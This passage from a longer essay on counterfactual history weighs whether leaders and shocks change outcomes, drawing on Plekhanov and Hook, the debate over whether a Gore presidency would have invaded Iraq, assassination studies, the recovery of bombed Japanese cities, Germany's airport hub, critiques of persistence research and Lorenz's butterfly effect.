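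But Plekhanov concedes that a more peaceful general might not have united Europe against France, and might have died in his palace in Paris instead of on St Helena. The Bourbon kings would then never have returned, and Louis-Philippe might have taken the throne in 1820 or 1825 rather than 1830. Plekhanov counts all this as detail, because the middle class ends up in power either way. The changes wash out at his level of description, but they would have mattered a great deal to the soldiers who died in Russia in 1812.

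Earlier in the essay Plekhanov puts replacement as a piece of arithmetic. Suppose an event needs a sum of circumstances S, and one person's efforts contribute an amount a. If that person drops out and somebody else contributes b, the sum becomes

S − a + b.

If b equals a, the event happens on time. If nobody makes up the loss, Plekhanov says, the event may come later, less fully or not at all. So whether a leader is replaceable depends on how large b is, which varies from case to case.

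The American philosopher Sidney Hook took up this question in *The Hero in History* (1943). He distinguished the "eventful" man, who matters because of the position he happens to be in, from the "event-making" man, whose own abilities help to create the opportunity. His test case for the second kind was Lenin in 1917. When Lenin reached Petrograd in April, leading Bolsheviks were willing to give the Provisional Government conditional support, and he talked the party out of it. In October he pushed a hesitant Central Committee towards an armed rising, over the opposition of Kamenev and Zinoviev. Hook looked for someone who might have done this in Lenin's place and found nobody. Trotsky had the ability, but he had joined the party only that summer and lacked Lenin's authority over it. Hook concluded that without Lenin there would have been no October Revolution.

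Plekhanov could answer that Hook had fallen for the optical illusion, since Trotsky never had to lead the party while Lenin was there to do it. This objection is fair, but it shows only that we cannot rule out a substitute. Hook has evidence that most of the available people did not want to do what Lenin did in April and October, and Engels's general rule is no reason to set that evidence aside.

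### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

George W. Bush became president in 2001 because he carried Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million. In March 2003 he invaded Iraq, chiefly on the grounds that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, had weapons of mass destruction, which Saddam did not have. Many accounts blame the war on Bush and the neoconservatives around him, officials and writers who wanted the United States to use its military supremacy against hostile regimes. If they are right, a few hundred more votes in Florida for Al Gore, Bill Clinton's vice president, would have prevented the war.

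The Canadian political scientist Frank Harvey disagrees. Dalhousie University (2009), where he taught, reported an early version of his argument soon after Bush left office, and he developed it in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011). He reasons that if the war required neoconservatives in a Bush administration, it would not have happened under Gore. So if Gore would also have gone to war, the neoconservatives were not necessary. Adeed Dawisha, in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy* (2013), a symposium on the book, sets out most of the evidence and finds it convincing.

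Harvey first argues that Gore himself was a hawk by any measure. As a candidate in April 2000, Gore said there could be no comprehensive peace while Saddam stayed in power. In 2002 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that America should act "with others, if possible; alone if we must". His likely advisers had also described Saddam as a menace and his removal as a legitimate goal. In a review of the book, Lebow objected that politicians often say one thing and do another. Harvey (2012) replied in *Author's Response to H-Diplo* that this caution applies to both sides, and that statements suggesting Gore would have stayed out of Iraq "don't exist".

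That is too strong. In September 2002 Gore warned that the chaos after a quick victory "could easily pose a far greater danger to the United States" than Saddam did. He did not rule out an invasion, but he doesn't sound eager to order one.

The intelligence failures support the argument more strongly. Several notorious claims proved baseless, including that Iraq was buying uranium in Africa and working with al-Qaeda. Harvey replies that these were a handful of the hundreds of estimates produced by several governments and the United Nations, and that almost all the estimates were badly wrong. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so the analysts were working from old information. As late as 6 March 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, submitted 175 pages of unresolved questions about Iraqi weapons. Lebow points out that foreign agencies relied partly on American information, so their agreement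 is weaker evidence than it seems. Harvey accepts this but says Gore would have received the same information, much of it compiled under George Tenet, the CIA director whom Bush kept on from the Clinton years.

Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, and Harvey expects it would have done the same for Gore. Dawisha agrees, because he says Democrats "overwhelmingly" backed the resolution (which he dates to July). In fact, 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted for it, and most House Democrats voted against it. Gore could probably still have won such a vote with Republican help. But Harvey's argument depends on some pressure on Gore to go to war, and a Congress willing to authorise war would not necessarily have applied it.

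Saddam would have acted much the same whoever was president. He had destroyed his weapons, but he feared that Iran and Israel would attack if they knew, so he also destroyed the records and kept his scientists from leaving the country. He did not believe the Americans would risk a ground war. His advisers might have corrected him, but he told them America was his "specialty". Dawisha, whose field is Iraqi politics, finds this part of the book especially persuasive.

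### From inspections to war

The last step in Harvey's argument is how Bush came to invade. In 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney and the neoconservatives wanted to bypass Congress and the United Nations. Bush instead took the advice of his secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair. The Security Council passed Resolution 1441 in November, weapons inspectors returned to Iraq, and American troops gathered nearby to make the threat of force credible. Gore had endorsed this strategy. According to Harvey, the strategy was path-dependent, meaning that each step made it harder to turn back, so any president would have ended up at war once inspections failed to settle the matter.

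This is the weakest step in Harvey's argument, because Gore could have done everything Harvey expects up to the winter of 2003 and then given the inspectors more time. Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist who studies how presidents choose military strategies, gives a reason he might have. Bush had come to office disdaining nation-building, the long work of rebuilding a country after a war, and he expected a short war that would remove Saddam and leave Iraq's institutions running. Gore believed in nation-building, and in the same 2002 speeches that Harvey uses as evidence of hawkishness, he kept asking what would happen after the invasion. He would have expected an invasion to lead to a long occupation, and he might well have decided against it for that reason.

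Harvey answers that Gore would probably have sent a much larger force, perhaps 400,000 troops, and could not have kept so many waiting in the desert through months of inspections. A large army would also have made him more confident of winning. Harvey adds that backing down would have been politically ruinous for a Democrat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Saunders cites research suggesting that voters may not punish a president who backs down, especially if he explains why. The expense of keeping an army in place matters, but only if Gore had already sent 400,000 troops, and a president who dreaded a long occupation might have threatened Iraq with fewer.

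Bruce Gilley, who agrees with Harvey about Gore, thinks diplomacy is the part of the story that could most easily have gone differently. France repeatedly said it would veto any resolution for war. Saddam's generals later said this was the main reason he defied the inspectors, because it persuaded him that America was bluffing. Harvey concludes that the French position made war more likely. According to Stephen Walt, writing in the same symposium, Harvey also suggests that Gore would have been more popular abroad than Bush and better placed to win the Security Council's approval.

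Together, these two claims weaken Harvey's argument. If a divided West encouraged Saddam to resist, and Gore could have united it, then Saddam might have taken the threat seriously and let the inspectors in. Dawisha has little doubt that the United States would have left Iraq alone if it had known that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Harvey's own evidence therefore suggests at least one way Gore's election could have led to peace.

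The arithmetic of chains applies here too. Suppose that, given the September attacks, there is a 0.9 chance that Gore turns to Iraq, a 0.9 chance that he then gets inspectors back under threat of force, and a 0.9 chance that Saddam fails to satisfy them. (These numbers are illustrative.) If Gore then invades with probability 0.9, the chance of war is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

and if the last step is an even bet, it is

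0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.36.

Harvey can establish the early links with little dispute and still be far from showing that Gore would "in all probability" have gone to war, which is how Dawisha states the conclusion.

These arguments all assume that the September attacks would still have happened, though Florida voted ten months before them. Walt notes that for Gore to face Bush's situation, his administration would also have had to miss the warnings about al-Qaeda. Similarly, the President Nixon in Lebow's counterfactual might never have faced the missile crisis. Harvey could reasonably say that nothing about Gore guaranteed better luck, but any estimate should still include the probability of the attacks.

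### The case against Bush's advisers

The critics in the symposium think Harvey blames the neoconservatives too little. Walt argues that they invented the idea of invading Iraq. Clinton had turned it down, and neither the State Department nor the Pentagon was asking for it. Four days after the September attacks, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, advised Bush to invade, without any evidence that Iraq was involved. Bush attacked Afghanistan first, but soon had the military begin planning for Iraq. Walt says that when Democrats called Saddam a danger in 2002, the administration had for months made it hard to say anything else.

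Lebow raised much the same objection about public opinion. Harvey replied that officials and members of Congress had been describing the threat from Iraq across three administrations, well before Bush started his campaign. That is true, but during the Clinton years Gore's colleagues responded to the threat by keeping up sanctions and bombing Iraq for four days in December 1998. The September 11 attacks might have changed their minds about an invasion, but Harvey has to establish that they would have.

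John Ehrenberg, another contributor, thinks Harvey ran the wrong test. Ehrenberg says one should keep Bush as president and remove the neoconservatives to find out whether they mattered. Putting Gore in the White House changes the president, the cabinet and the party in power at once. Ehrenberg also rightly points out that the neoconservatives may have caused the war Bush fought even if Gore would have gone to war too, just as an arsonist who burns down a house has caused the fire even if someone else was about to set it alight.

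Walt also allows that Gore might have given in to the same outside pressure, from neoconservative writers and pro-Israel organisations, but says this would only show that their influence did not depend on who was president. Harvey's inference works only if electing Gore removes the neoconservatives' influence. If they could have swayed Gore from outside the government, he could have gone to war and Walt could still be right that there would have been no war without them.

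Lebow had scoffed at Harvey's thesis before reading the book. In a later exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, he still credited Harvey with "demolishing" the neoconservative thesis. Harvey shows that Bush's advisers could not have produced the war alone and that many people who disliked them shared their premises, but not that Gore would have made the same final decision as Bush.

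A war under Gore would also have been different. A plan for the occupation and a far larger force might have changed the years after the invasion, although Saunders warns that a better-prepared intervention might have struggled too. Harvey may be right that the United States would have invaded Iraq whichever way Florida voted, but the course of the occupation could still have depended on who won.

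Gilley compares the dispute to one about Vietnam. In October 1963 President Kennedy decided to start withdrawing American forces and to finish by the end of 1965. The next month Lee Harvey Oswald killed him, and Lyndon Johnson took the country deeper into the war. By Gilley's account, most of the scholars and former officials at a 2005 conference thought Kennedy would have had to reverse his decision because South Vietnam's government was collapsing, its enemies were attacking American bases, and hawks were gaining influence in Washington. Others still think Kennedy would have withdrawn. Neither side can observe what he would have done, just as no one can observe a Gore presidency.

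### Bullets that missed

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken got round this in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by collecting many assassination attempts and comparing those that killed the leader with those that failed. Comparing countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where nobody tried would be no use, because assassins tend to strike in troubled places, and a country in turmoil may change its government or go to war whatever happens to its ruler.

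On 8 November 1939 a bomb wrecked a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Adolf Hitler had finished speaking there and left. Neither Germany's institutions nor its prospects in the war determined those thirteen minutes. If this kind of luck decides which leaders survive, then countries whose leaders were killed and countries whose leaders survived should be alike on average before the attempt, like the groups of patients in a randomized medical trial. Any difference that appears afterwards is probably due to the leader's death.

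Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target. For the main comparison they kept the 251 in which the attacker used the weapon, for example by firing a gun or setting off a bomb. This matters because a dictator with good police may catch plotters early, and his survival would then reflect the strength of his regime. A little under one in four of these 251 attempts succeeded. Guns kill more often than bombs, so the outcome still wasn't entirely luck, and the researchers adjusted for the weapon. They also checked that countries whose leaders were killed had looked similar beforehand to those whose leaders survived.

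After the assassination of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures rather than happen through coups or similar means. On average, these differences were still present ten years later, but surviving autocrats also die eventually, and some of their countries may have caught up afterwards.

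Jones and Olken found no such effect when the leader led a democracy. A democracy has rules for choosing a successor, and its courts and legislature stay in place. An autocrat may be most of what holds his regime together. Plekhanov similarly argued that a society's form of organisation decides how much one person's character can matter. His example was Louis XV, whose mistress kept an incompetent general in command because nobody had the power to stop her.

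The results for war are less clear. Where a small conflict was already going on, the death of a leader tended to make it worse. There was weaker evidence that a death helped to end large wars sooner, and little sign that it started new ones. (Franz Ferdinand would not count in these figures, since he was an heir and not yet a ruler.)

Part of the 13-point gap may come from countries that became harsher after a failed attempt, for instance because the survivor took revenge on his opponents. The estimate is also rough, because there were only 59 deaths, some of them in democracies.

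It is still enough to count against a general rule that someone always takes the leader's place and events follow the same course. If that rule held, an autocrat's death would not change how often countries moved to democracy, on average. A gap of 13 points implies that in at least 13 countries out of 100, the leader's death or survival decided whether the country moved to democracy in the period measured. Engels could still say that democracy would arrive in the long run, but he would have to give up any claim about when it would arrive.

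We can infer less about a single country from the average, and how much less depends on the underlying rates. Suppose that 18 in 100 autocracies become democratic after an assassination and 5 in 100 after a failed attempt. (Jones and Olken found a gap of this size, but the two rates are invented.) At most 5 of the 18 would have become democratic anyway, so the death made the difference in at least 13. If we know only that an assassin killed an autocrat and that democracy followed, the chance that the death was necessary is at least 13/18, or about 72 percent. We can't tell from these figures which of the 18 countries would have stayed autocratic if the assassin had missed.

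In 95 of the hundred invented countries, the autocrat survived and the country stayed autocratic, as in Germany after the attempt on Hitler in 1939. Between 13 and 18 of them, or 14 to 19 percent, would have become democratic if the assassin had succeeded. The exact number is uncertain because some deaths may also have prevented a move to democracy that would otherwise have happened. This range is a sensible first guess about an unknown dictator, but a historian of Germany should adjust it a long way, knowing that Hitler had named Hermann Göring as his successor two months before the attempt and that the country was at war.

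The finding about democracies doesn't settle the argument over Gore either. Jones and Olken measured what happened to political institutions, and the American constitution would have survived either winner in 2000. Large effects in opposite directions can also average to zero. If replacing the president would cause a war in ten cases and prevent a war in ten others, the average effect on war is zero, even though the choice of president mattered in all twenty.

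## Bombed cities that recovered and an airport hub that never moved back

Jones and Olken's comparison of assassination attempts also works for places, provided that a disaster hits some cities and spares others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Economists have used the Second World War in this way to study Japanese cities, and the later partition of Germany to study German airports. The bombing of Japan was by far the more violent shock, yet after twenty years its effect on the cities' relative sizes had almost disappeared. Partition moved Germany's main airport hub from Berlin to Frankfurt, and the hub stayed there after reunification.

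### Japan's cities after the bombing

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, most heavily in the last five months of the war. They destroyed 2.2 million buildings, almost half the buildings in the targeted cities, and killed about 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half their population as people died or fled. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked whether these cities ever regained their earlier place among Japan's cities.

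Their data cover 303 cities that had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925, with a population count every five years until 1965 (the 1945 census took place in 1947). About 80 percent of the cities came through the war almost untouched, often for reasons that had little to do with their economies. Sapporo was too far north for most of the bombers. The Americans spared Kyoto because they thought destroying such a historic city might stiffen Japanese resistance. Nagasaki was hit by the second atomic bomb only because cloud hid the primary target, Kokura.

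Economists had three explanations for why some cities are larger than others, and each implied a different outcome for a bombed city. If a city's size is just the sum of past accidents, nothing restores it after a loss, so the loss is permanent. If size depends on lasting features of the site, such as a harbour or a wide plain, the city should recover, because those features survive bombing. If people and firms mainly want to be near other people and firms, a city that loses enough of them might keep shrinking after the bombing stops.

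Davis and Weinstein measured each city by the logarithm of its share of the national population. They treated this as a fixed level for the city plus a disturbance, and supposed that a fraction ρ of any disturbance is left one period later. A city that loses an amount L during the war then regains (1 − ρ)L afterwards. If we regress growth after the war on growth during it, we should therefore find

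coefficient = ρ − 1,

which is 0 if wartime losses are permanent and −1 if cities make them up completely. Cities also grew or shrank between 1940 and 1947 for reasons unrelated to bombs, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head.

The coefficient for growth from 1947 to 1960 was −1.048, which implies a full recovery. This could overstate the recovery if the Americans happened to bomb fast-growing cities more heavily, since those cities would have grown quickly after the war anyway. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for growth before the war, the coefficient shrank to −0.759, meaning that a city whose share had dropped by 20 percent had regained about three-quarters of the loss by 1960. When they extended the period to 1965, the coefficient was −1.027, so the typical city had made up the whole loss by then.

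Government money explains little of the recovery. The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. The four cities that received the most money per person were small northern cities that bombers had never targeted.

A more serious worry is that people were simply going home. In the 144 cities that had casualties, an average of only 1 percent of residents died, and the population fell mostly because people lost their houses and moved away. They might have returned more for family ties than for any advantage of the site.

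Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the best test of this, because so many of their residents could not return. Davis and Weinstein put the immediate deaths from the bombs at 20.8 percent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's, though they think these figures are too low. Newcomers had reasons to stay away, since many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and other cities of similar size were nearby. Even so, both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer than most.

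On this account, bombed cities recover because their sites are still valuable. Kure, a naval port that Davis and Weinstein left out of their data, is an example of a site whose value changed. Its population rose by half between 1925 and 1940 as Japan built up its fleet. The Americans bombed it heavily, and it then went back to its earlier size because there was almost no demand for warships after the war.

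Each city recovered its share of the population. Hiroshima did so partly with people who had never lived there, and its streets had to be rebuilt. A more detailed measure could still have shown a lasting change in the cities' industries, so Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. They found that a bombed city typically recovered its earlier industries too.

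### Germany's air hub

An air hub is an airport where many passengers change planes. In 1937 Berlin had the busiest airport in Europe and handled 30.8 percent of Germany's air passengers, while Frankfurt handled 9.5 percent. After the war, the division of Germany left West Berlin about 200 kilometres inside East Germany, and aircraft from West Germany could reach it only along a few permitted corridors. Frankfurt had overtaken Berlin by 1960, and in 1988 the shares were nearly reversed, with Frankfurt handling 36.5 percent of West German passengers and Berlin 8.4 percent.

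Germany reunited in October 1990, and parliament voted the following year to move back to Berlin. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, followed the airports until 2002 and found no sign of the hub moving back as well. Berlin's share drifted slightly down and Frankfurt's slightly up, much as they had in the 1980s. (Berlin's new airport, which planners expected to open in 2011, opened in 2020, and Frankfurt kept the hub.)

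Redding and colleagues ran several tests of the simplest explanation, which is that Frankfurt is now the better place for a hub and the move only looks like an accident of history.

"History and Industry Location" compares Germany with fifteen other western European countries. In all fifteen, the busiest airport of 1937 was still the busiest in 2002, and it served the country's largest city. In Germany, Berlin had fallen from first to fourth in air traffic, though it was still by far the largest city. This suggests that without partition the hub would have stayed in Berlin.

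Frankfurt is about as close to the rest of the world as Berlin is. The average distance to the destinations in the study's data is 3,818 kilometres from Frankfurt and 3,838 from Berlin. New York is a little nearer to Frankfurt, and Tokyo a little nearer to Berlin. The study also estimated how distance affects passenger numbers, and the differences between German airports were far too small to account for Frankfurt's lead.

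Frankfurt doesn't have more local customers either. Only 4.55 million of its 24 million departing passengers in 2002 had come from within 50 kilometres. Berlin had 5.07 million such passengers, and Munich and Düsseldorf had over 4 million each. Nearly half of the people boarding at Frankfurt were changing planes. Most of the rest had travelled more than 50 kilometres overland, many presumably because a hub offers flights that their own airport doesn't.

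Finally, Redding and colleagues estimated the value of moving the hub. A change of 2.5 million passengers a year, at a generous profit of €10 each and a discount rate of 3 percent, would be worth about €0.86 billion over all future years. At the €2.53 per passenger that large German airports earned in 2005, it would be worth only about €0.22 billion. The planned terminal buildings in Berlin were expected to cost around €2 billion and were at best a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt.

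These figures are rough and apply to a single planner who decides for the whole country. In reality, a return to Berlin is even less likely because the airports are separate companies, and Berlin would have had to win traffic from a rival that had already paid for its runways.

### Why the hub moved once and not twice

Their model of the hub comes down to a comparison. Let Ω be the value of having the hub in a given city over all future years, and H the cost of creating a hub. An airline moves only if

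Ω(new city) − Ω(old city) > H.

Suppose an airline's hub is worth €12 billion in Berlin and €10 billion in Frankfurt, and creating a hub costs €5 billion. (These numbers are invented.) Before partition, the airline has no reason to move, because it would spend €5 billion on a hub worth €2 billion less. Partition cuts the value of a Berlin hub to €3 billion, so moving to Frankfurt gains €7 billion at a cost of €5 billion, and the airline moves. Reunification restores Berlin's value to €12 billion, but moving back would gain only €2 billion and still cost €5 billion. The airline therefore stays in Frankfurt, even though partition has ended and Berlin is again the slightly better site.

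In this example, partition had to reduce Berlin's value by more than 7 to move the hub. Because a hub's value depends on future years, the expected length of a disturbance matters as much as its severity. Ignoring discounting, a loss of 0.4 a year comes to 0.8 if people expect it to last two years and 16 if they expect it to last forty. Few people thought partition was temporary. In West German polls in the 1980s, fewer than 10 percent of respondents expected to see reunification in their lifetimes.

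### One resting point or several

A resting point, which economists call a stable equilibrium, is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Japan's cities behaved as if each had one resting point, while the German hub seems to have had several. A hypothetical port handles 40 percent of its region's trade, and each year its share moves halfway towards a resting point. In region A, the only resting point is 40 percent. In region B, shippers prefer a port that other shippers use, and there is a second resting point at 10 percent. The port's share in region B moves towards 40 percent if it is above a threshold of 24 percent, and towards 10 percent if it is below.

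A storm now costs the port either 10 or 20 points.

| | Region A, loss of 10 | Region A, loss of 20 | Region B, loss of 10 | Region B, loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the storm | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 year later | 35 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| 2 years later | 37.5 | 35 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 years later | 38.75 | 37.5 | 38.75 | 11.25 |
| In the end | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The regions are indistinguishable after the smaller loss, but the larger one makes the port in region B keep losing trade long after the weather has cleared.

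A small disturbance that lasts can do the same. Suppose a boycott, rather than a storm, takes 10 points off the port's share each year after that year's partial recovery. In region B the share falls to 30, then 25, then 22.5. The port recovers if the boycott ends after one or two years, but a third year takes the share below 24, and ending the boycott then no longer brings the trade back. In region A the share would sink towards 20 while the boycott lasted and return to 40 whenever it ended.

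Davis and Weinstein's 2008 article tests whether cities have one resting point or several. If there is one, a city should fully recover from a loss of any size. If there are several, cities that lost more than some threshold should settle at a new level. They found no sign of such a threshold in population, total manufacturing or individual industries. But they had to assume that the threshold was the same proportional loss everywhere, so that if a 40 percent loss was enough to move Tokyo to a new level, it was also enough to move Osaka. If thresholds differ from place to place, their effect would be harder to detect.

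Redding and colleagues doubt that bombing is a strong enough test. People who build factories and houses look decades ahead, and a few months of air raids may not change what they expect. Roads and some buildings survived to guide reconstruction, and property rights may have encouraged people to rebuild in the same places. Studies of other bombed countries mostly match the Japanese results. Redding and colleagues cite work showing that West German cities recovered quickly, and that even the heavy bombing of Vietnam had little lasting effect on where people live. Two studies by Bosker and co-authors did find some permanent change among West German cities, though new economic conditions after the war could explain it.

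It is therefore safer to conclude that the bombing did not push Japanese cities past a threshold than to conclude that no threshold existed. The German evidence that more than one outcome can be stable is good, but it comes from one relocation in one industry, which was chosen because hubs are so expensive to create.

### Are neighbouring places separate evidence?

In research on historical persistence, many economists have claimed much longer-lasting effects than these. They link events in a place to conditions there centuries later, such as medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis, or the slave trade to poor development in parts of Africa. If these findings are sound, many changes in history never washed out. But Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, thinks the statistics behind many of the findings are unreliable.

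He objects that neighbouring places resemble each other. If a researcher has data on 250 towns in ten districts, and the towns within each district are nearly identical, she has closer to ten pieces of evidence than 250. The usual formulas may treat all 250 as independent and make her result look far more certain than it is. Broad geographical trends cause a similar problem. Northern and southern Italy differ in so many ways that almost any two things that vary from north to south will appear to be related.

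*The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly 2019) compared the results of 27 prominent studies with what random patterns on a map would produce. *Understanding Persistence* (Kelly 2020) allowed for geographical trends in 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024) make the argument most fully in a later paper, also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, which the *Journal of International Economics* published in 2025.

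Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two values independently of each other but made nearby towns similar. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually take a value beyond about 2 in either direction as a sign of a real relationship. With no relationship, this should happen about 5 percent of the time. It happened in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 8 percent the t-statistic was beyond 4.

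They then reanalysed one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies, with controls for geographical trends and standard errors that allow for neighbouring places being similar. Only 2 of the 30 remained significant at the 5 percent level, and 2 more at the 10 percent level.

Conley and Kelly acknowledge some limits that defenders of a particular study can cite. They did not try to replicate any study in full, and they accept that a study's other results may hold up better than the one they chose. They also say that a statistically insignificant effect may still be real, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their work removes much of the evidence that old events have lasting effects, but it provides no evidence that the effects fade.

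The same doubt applies to the Japanese cities. Davis and Weinstein don't mention any correction for similarity between neighbouring cities, and the bombing followed a regional pattern, with the north mostly out of range. The industrial cities that suffered most might also have boomed in the 1950s for reasons unrelated to the bombing. Allowing for prewar growth solves some of these problems, but perhaps not all.

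Conley and Kelly's imaginary towns give a rough idea of how much the resemblance between neighbouring cities matters. The 1965 estimate of −1.027 has a standard error of 0.163, so its t-statistic is about −6.3. In the simulation, chance alone produced a value beyond 5.9 only 1 percent of the time. If Japanese cities resemble their neighbours no more than the imaginary towns do, we can still reject the idea that the losses were permanent. Full recovery is less certain. The simulation puts the 5 percent cutoff at 4.4 instead of 2, so the margin of error is 4.4 × 0.163, or about 0.72. The true coefficient could lie between −0.31 and −1.74, which means a city might have regained as little as a third of its loss.

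### Why the larger shock faded

Like the Spanish conquest of England that Martin and Parker imagined, the bombing of Japan was an enormous change whose effects might largely disappear within decades. It destroyed what people had built but left most of their reasons for building there. Hiroshima's trade had no other obvious city to move to, and nobody had spent forty years setting up a replacement. Partition did much less physical harm to Berlin's airports than an air raid could have. But it lasted long enough for airlines to build up their connections in Frankfurt, and by 1990 leaving would have meant paying for another hub.

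Anyone who argues that events would have returned to their course after a disturbance must show both that the old conditions would have come back and that they would have been strong enough to undo what people had built in the meantime. When Engels expressed confidence that France would have found another Napoleon, he assumed that the country could settle into only one kind of government. If a country can settle into more than one, a few years under a different ruler might be enough to keep it from returning to its original course.

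A fairly small decision may have put Germany's airport hub in Frankfurt. Before the war, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had about a tenth of the country's air passengers. In 1948 the American military made Frankfurt the European terminal of its air transport service. The airport became the main base for the Berlin airlift, which supplied the city during the Soviet blockade, and gained a second runway. Redding and colleagues think this early advantage is the most likely reason Frankfurt pulled ahead.

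Munich was also in the American occupation zone, so a small change to history could have led the military to choose it instead of Frankfurt. In broad terms, little would have changed, since West Germany would probably still have had one dominant hub and Berlin would still have lost that role. But nobody would have had much reason to move the hub from Munich to Frankfurt later, since Redding and colleagues estimate that moving today's hub to Munich would change total passenger numbers only slightly.

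## Weather models and music charts: systems that can be run again

Researchers can easily rerun a computer model of the weather with one small change, but nobody can go back to 1948, put the American air terminal in Munich and see where Germany's hub ends up. A researcher stops the model, alters one number, restarts it from the same moment and compares the two runs day by day. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz did this by accident in about 1960.

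Lorenz wanted a closer look at part of a simulation, so he typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the computer. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, and the results looked nothing like the first run. He suspected a faulty vacuum tube. But as he recalls in a passage reprinted in BBVA OpenMind's *When Lorenz Discovered the Butterfly Effect*, the new figures had matched the old ones at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it. The differences doubled about every four days, and during the second month all resemblance disappeared. The printer had rounded the numbers. Popik, in *Does the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil set off a tornado in Texas?*, reports that Lorenz had entered 0.506 where the computer held 0.506127.

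These details are consistent. The rounding error, 0.000127, is about 1/4000 of the full number. Twelve doublings multiply the error by 4,096, which makes it about as large as the number itself. At four days per doubling, this takes 48 days, which falls in the second month.

In general, if e is the starting error, S the size at which an error makes the forecast worthless, and d the doubling time, the forecast lasts for

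T = d × log₂(S/e).

If errors double every two days, an initial error of one-thousandth of the forecast value grows as large as the value itself in about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by only about twenty.

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied equations that involve no chance, since each state completely determines the next. He found that states differing by "imperceptible amounts" could still develop into very different ones. He also showed that these differences have a limit. In the systems he studied, heating adds energy and friction removes it. When there is too much energy, friction removes it faster than heating can replace it, so every run ends up within the same limited range of states. Two runs can become about as different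 as the weather on two randomly chosen days, but no more than that.

### Butterflies and the two-week limit

Lorenz (1972), in a talk titled *Predictability*, asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, partly because he suspected that a disturbance might not cross the equator. He also pointed out that if one flap could cause a tornado, it could equally well prevent one, and so could the flaps of millions of other butterflies. He proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

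A single storm might depend on a butterfly even if the number of storms in a decade does not. Lorenz thought weekly average temperatures and rainfall totals might be predictable further ahead than day-to-day weather.

The formula above is too optimistic for the weather itself, because it implies that forecasters can look as far ahead as they like if they keep improving their measurements. RealClimate (2008), a website run by climate scientists, likewise counts one extra doubling time for every halving of the error. But forecasters who measure finer details have to deal with errors that grow faster. Lorenz reported that errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, while errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less and then spread to the large patterns.

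Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows the consequence with a simplified example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the model gives good forecasts for seven days, and that halving the boxes exposes errors that grow twice as fast as before. The improvement adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75, and so on, for a total of

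7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Palmer estimates that day-to-day weather can be forecast only about two weeks ahead on average, however small the boxes in the model become. He acknowledges that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have such a limit.

The limit on forecasting varies with the weather. In a model with 28 variables, Lorenz found that errors of a realistic size took between a few days and a few weeks to ruin a forecast, depending on the initial wind pattern. *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*, from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, likewise explains that small errors hardly affect the outcome from some starting states, while from others the forecasts soon separate. Forecasters typically run about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting points to find out how sensitive the current weather is to small errors. In Lebow's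 account of Europe, the effect of a provocation also depended on when it came, because Berlin was much less willing to risk war in 1912 or 1913 than in 1914.

A model that predicts the weather well can still be wrong about what a small change would do. Palmer describes a 2023 test by Tobias Selz and George Craig of the German Aerospace Center, who ran pairs of forecasts whose starting points differed by a thousandth of the usual amount. The small-scale differences grew quickly in models built on the physics of the atmosphere, but did not grow in Pangu, an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on past weather data. Pangu's training data included no case in which the small-scale errors began so small. This result is a problem for people who argue about counterfactuals, because a good record of prediction is often the only evidence for a theory of history.

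### The same century, thirty times

Climate scientists use the same method over much longer periods. In 2015 Jennifer Kay and colleagues published the Large Ensemble of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), an American climate model. They simulated the years from 1920 to 2100 thirty times with the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences. The runs differed only in their starting air temperatures, by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree, which is no more than a rounding error. Even if such a difference took two days to double, it would reach a full degree in about three months, so the thirty runs have unrelated weather for nearly the whole period.

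All thirty runs warm substantially over the long term. Over a few decades, though, a region may warm quickly in one run and hardly at all in another. In some runs, even the global average temperature stops rising for a decade.

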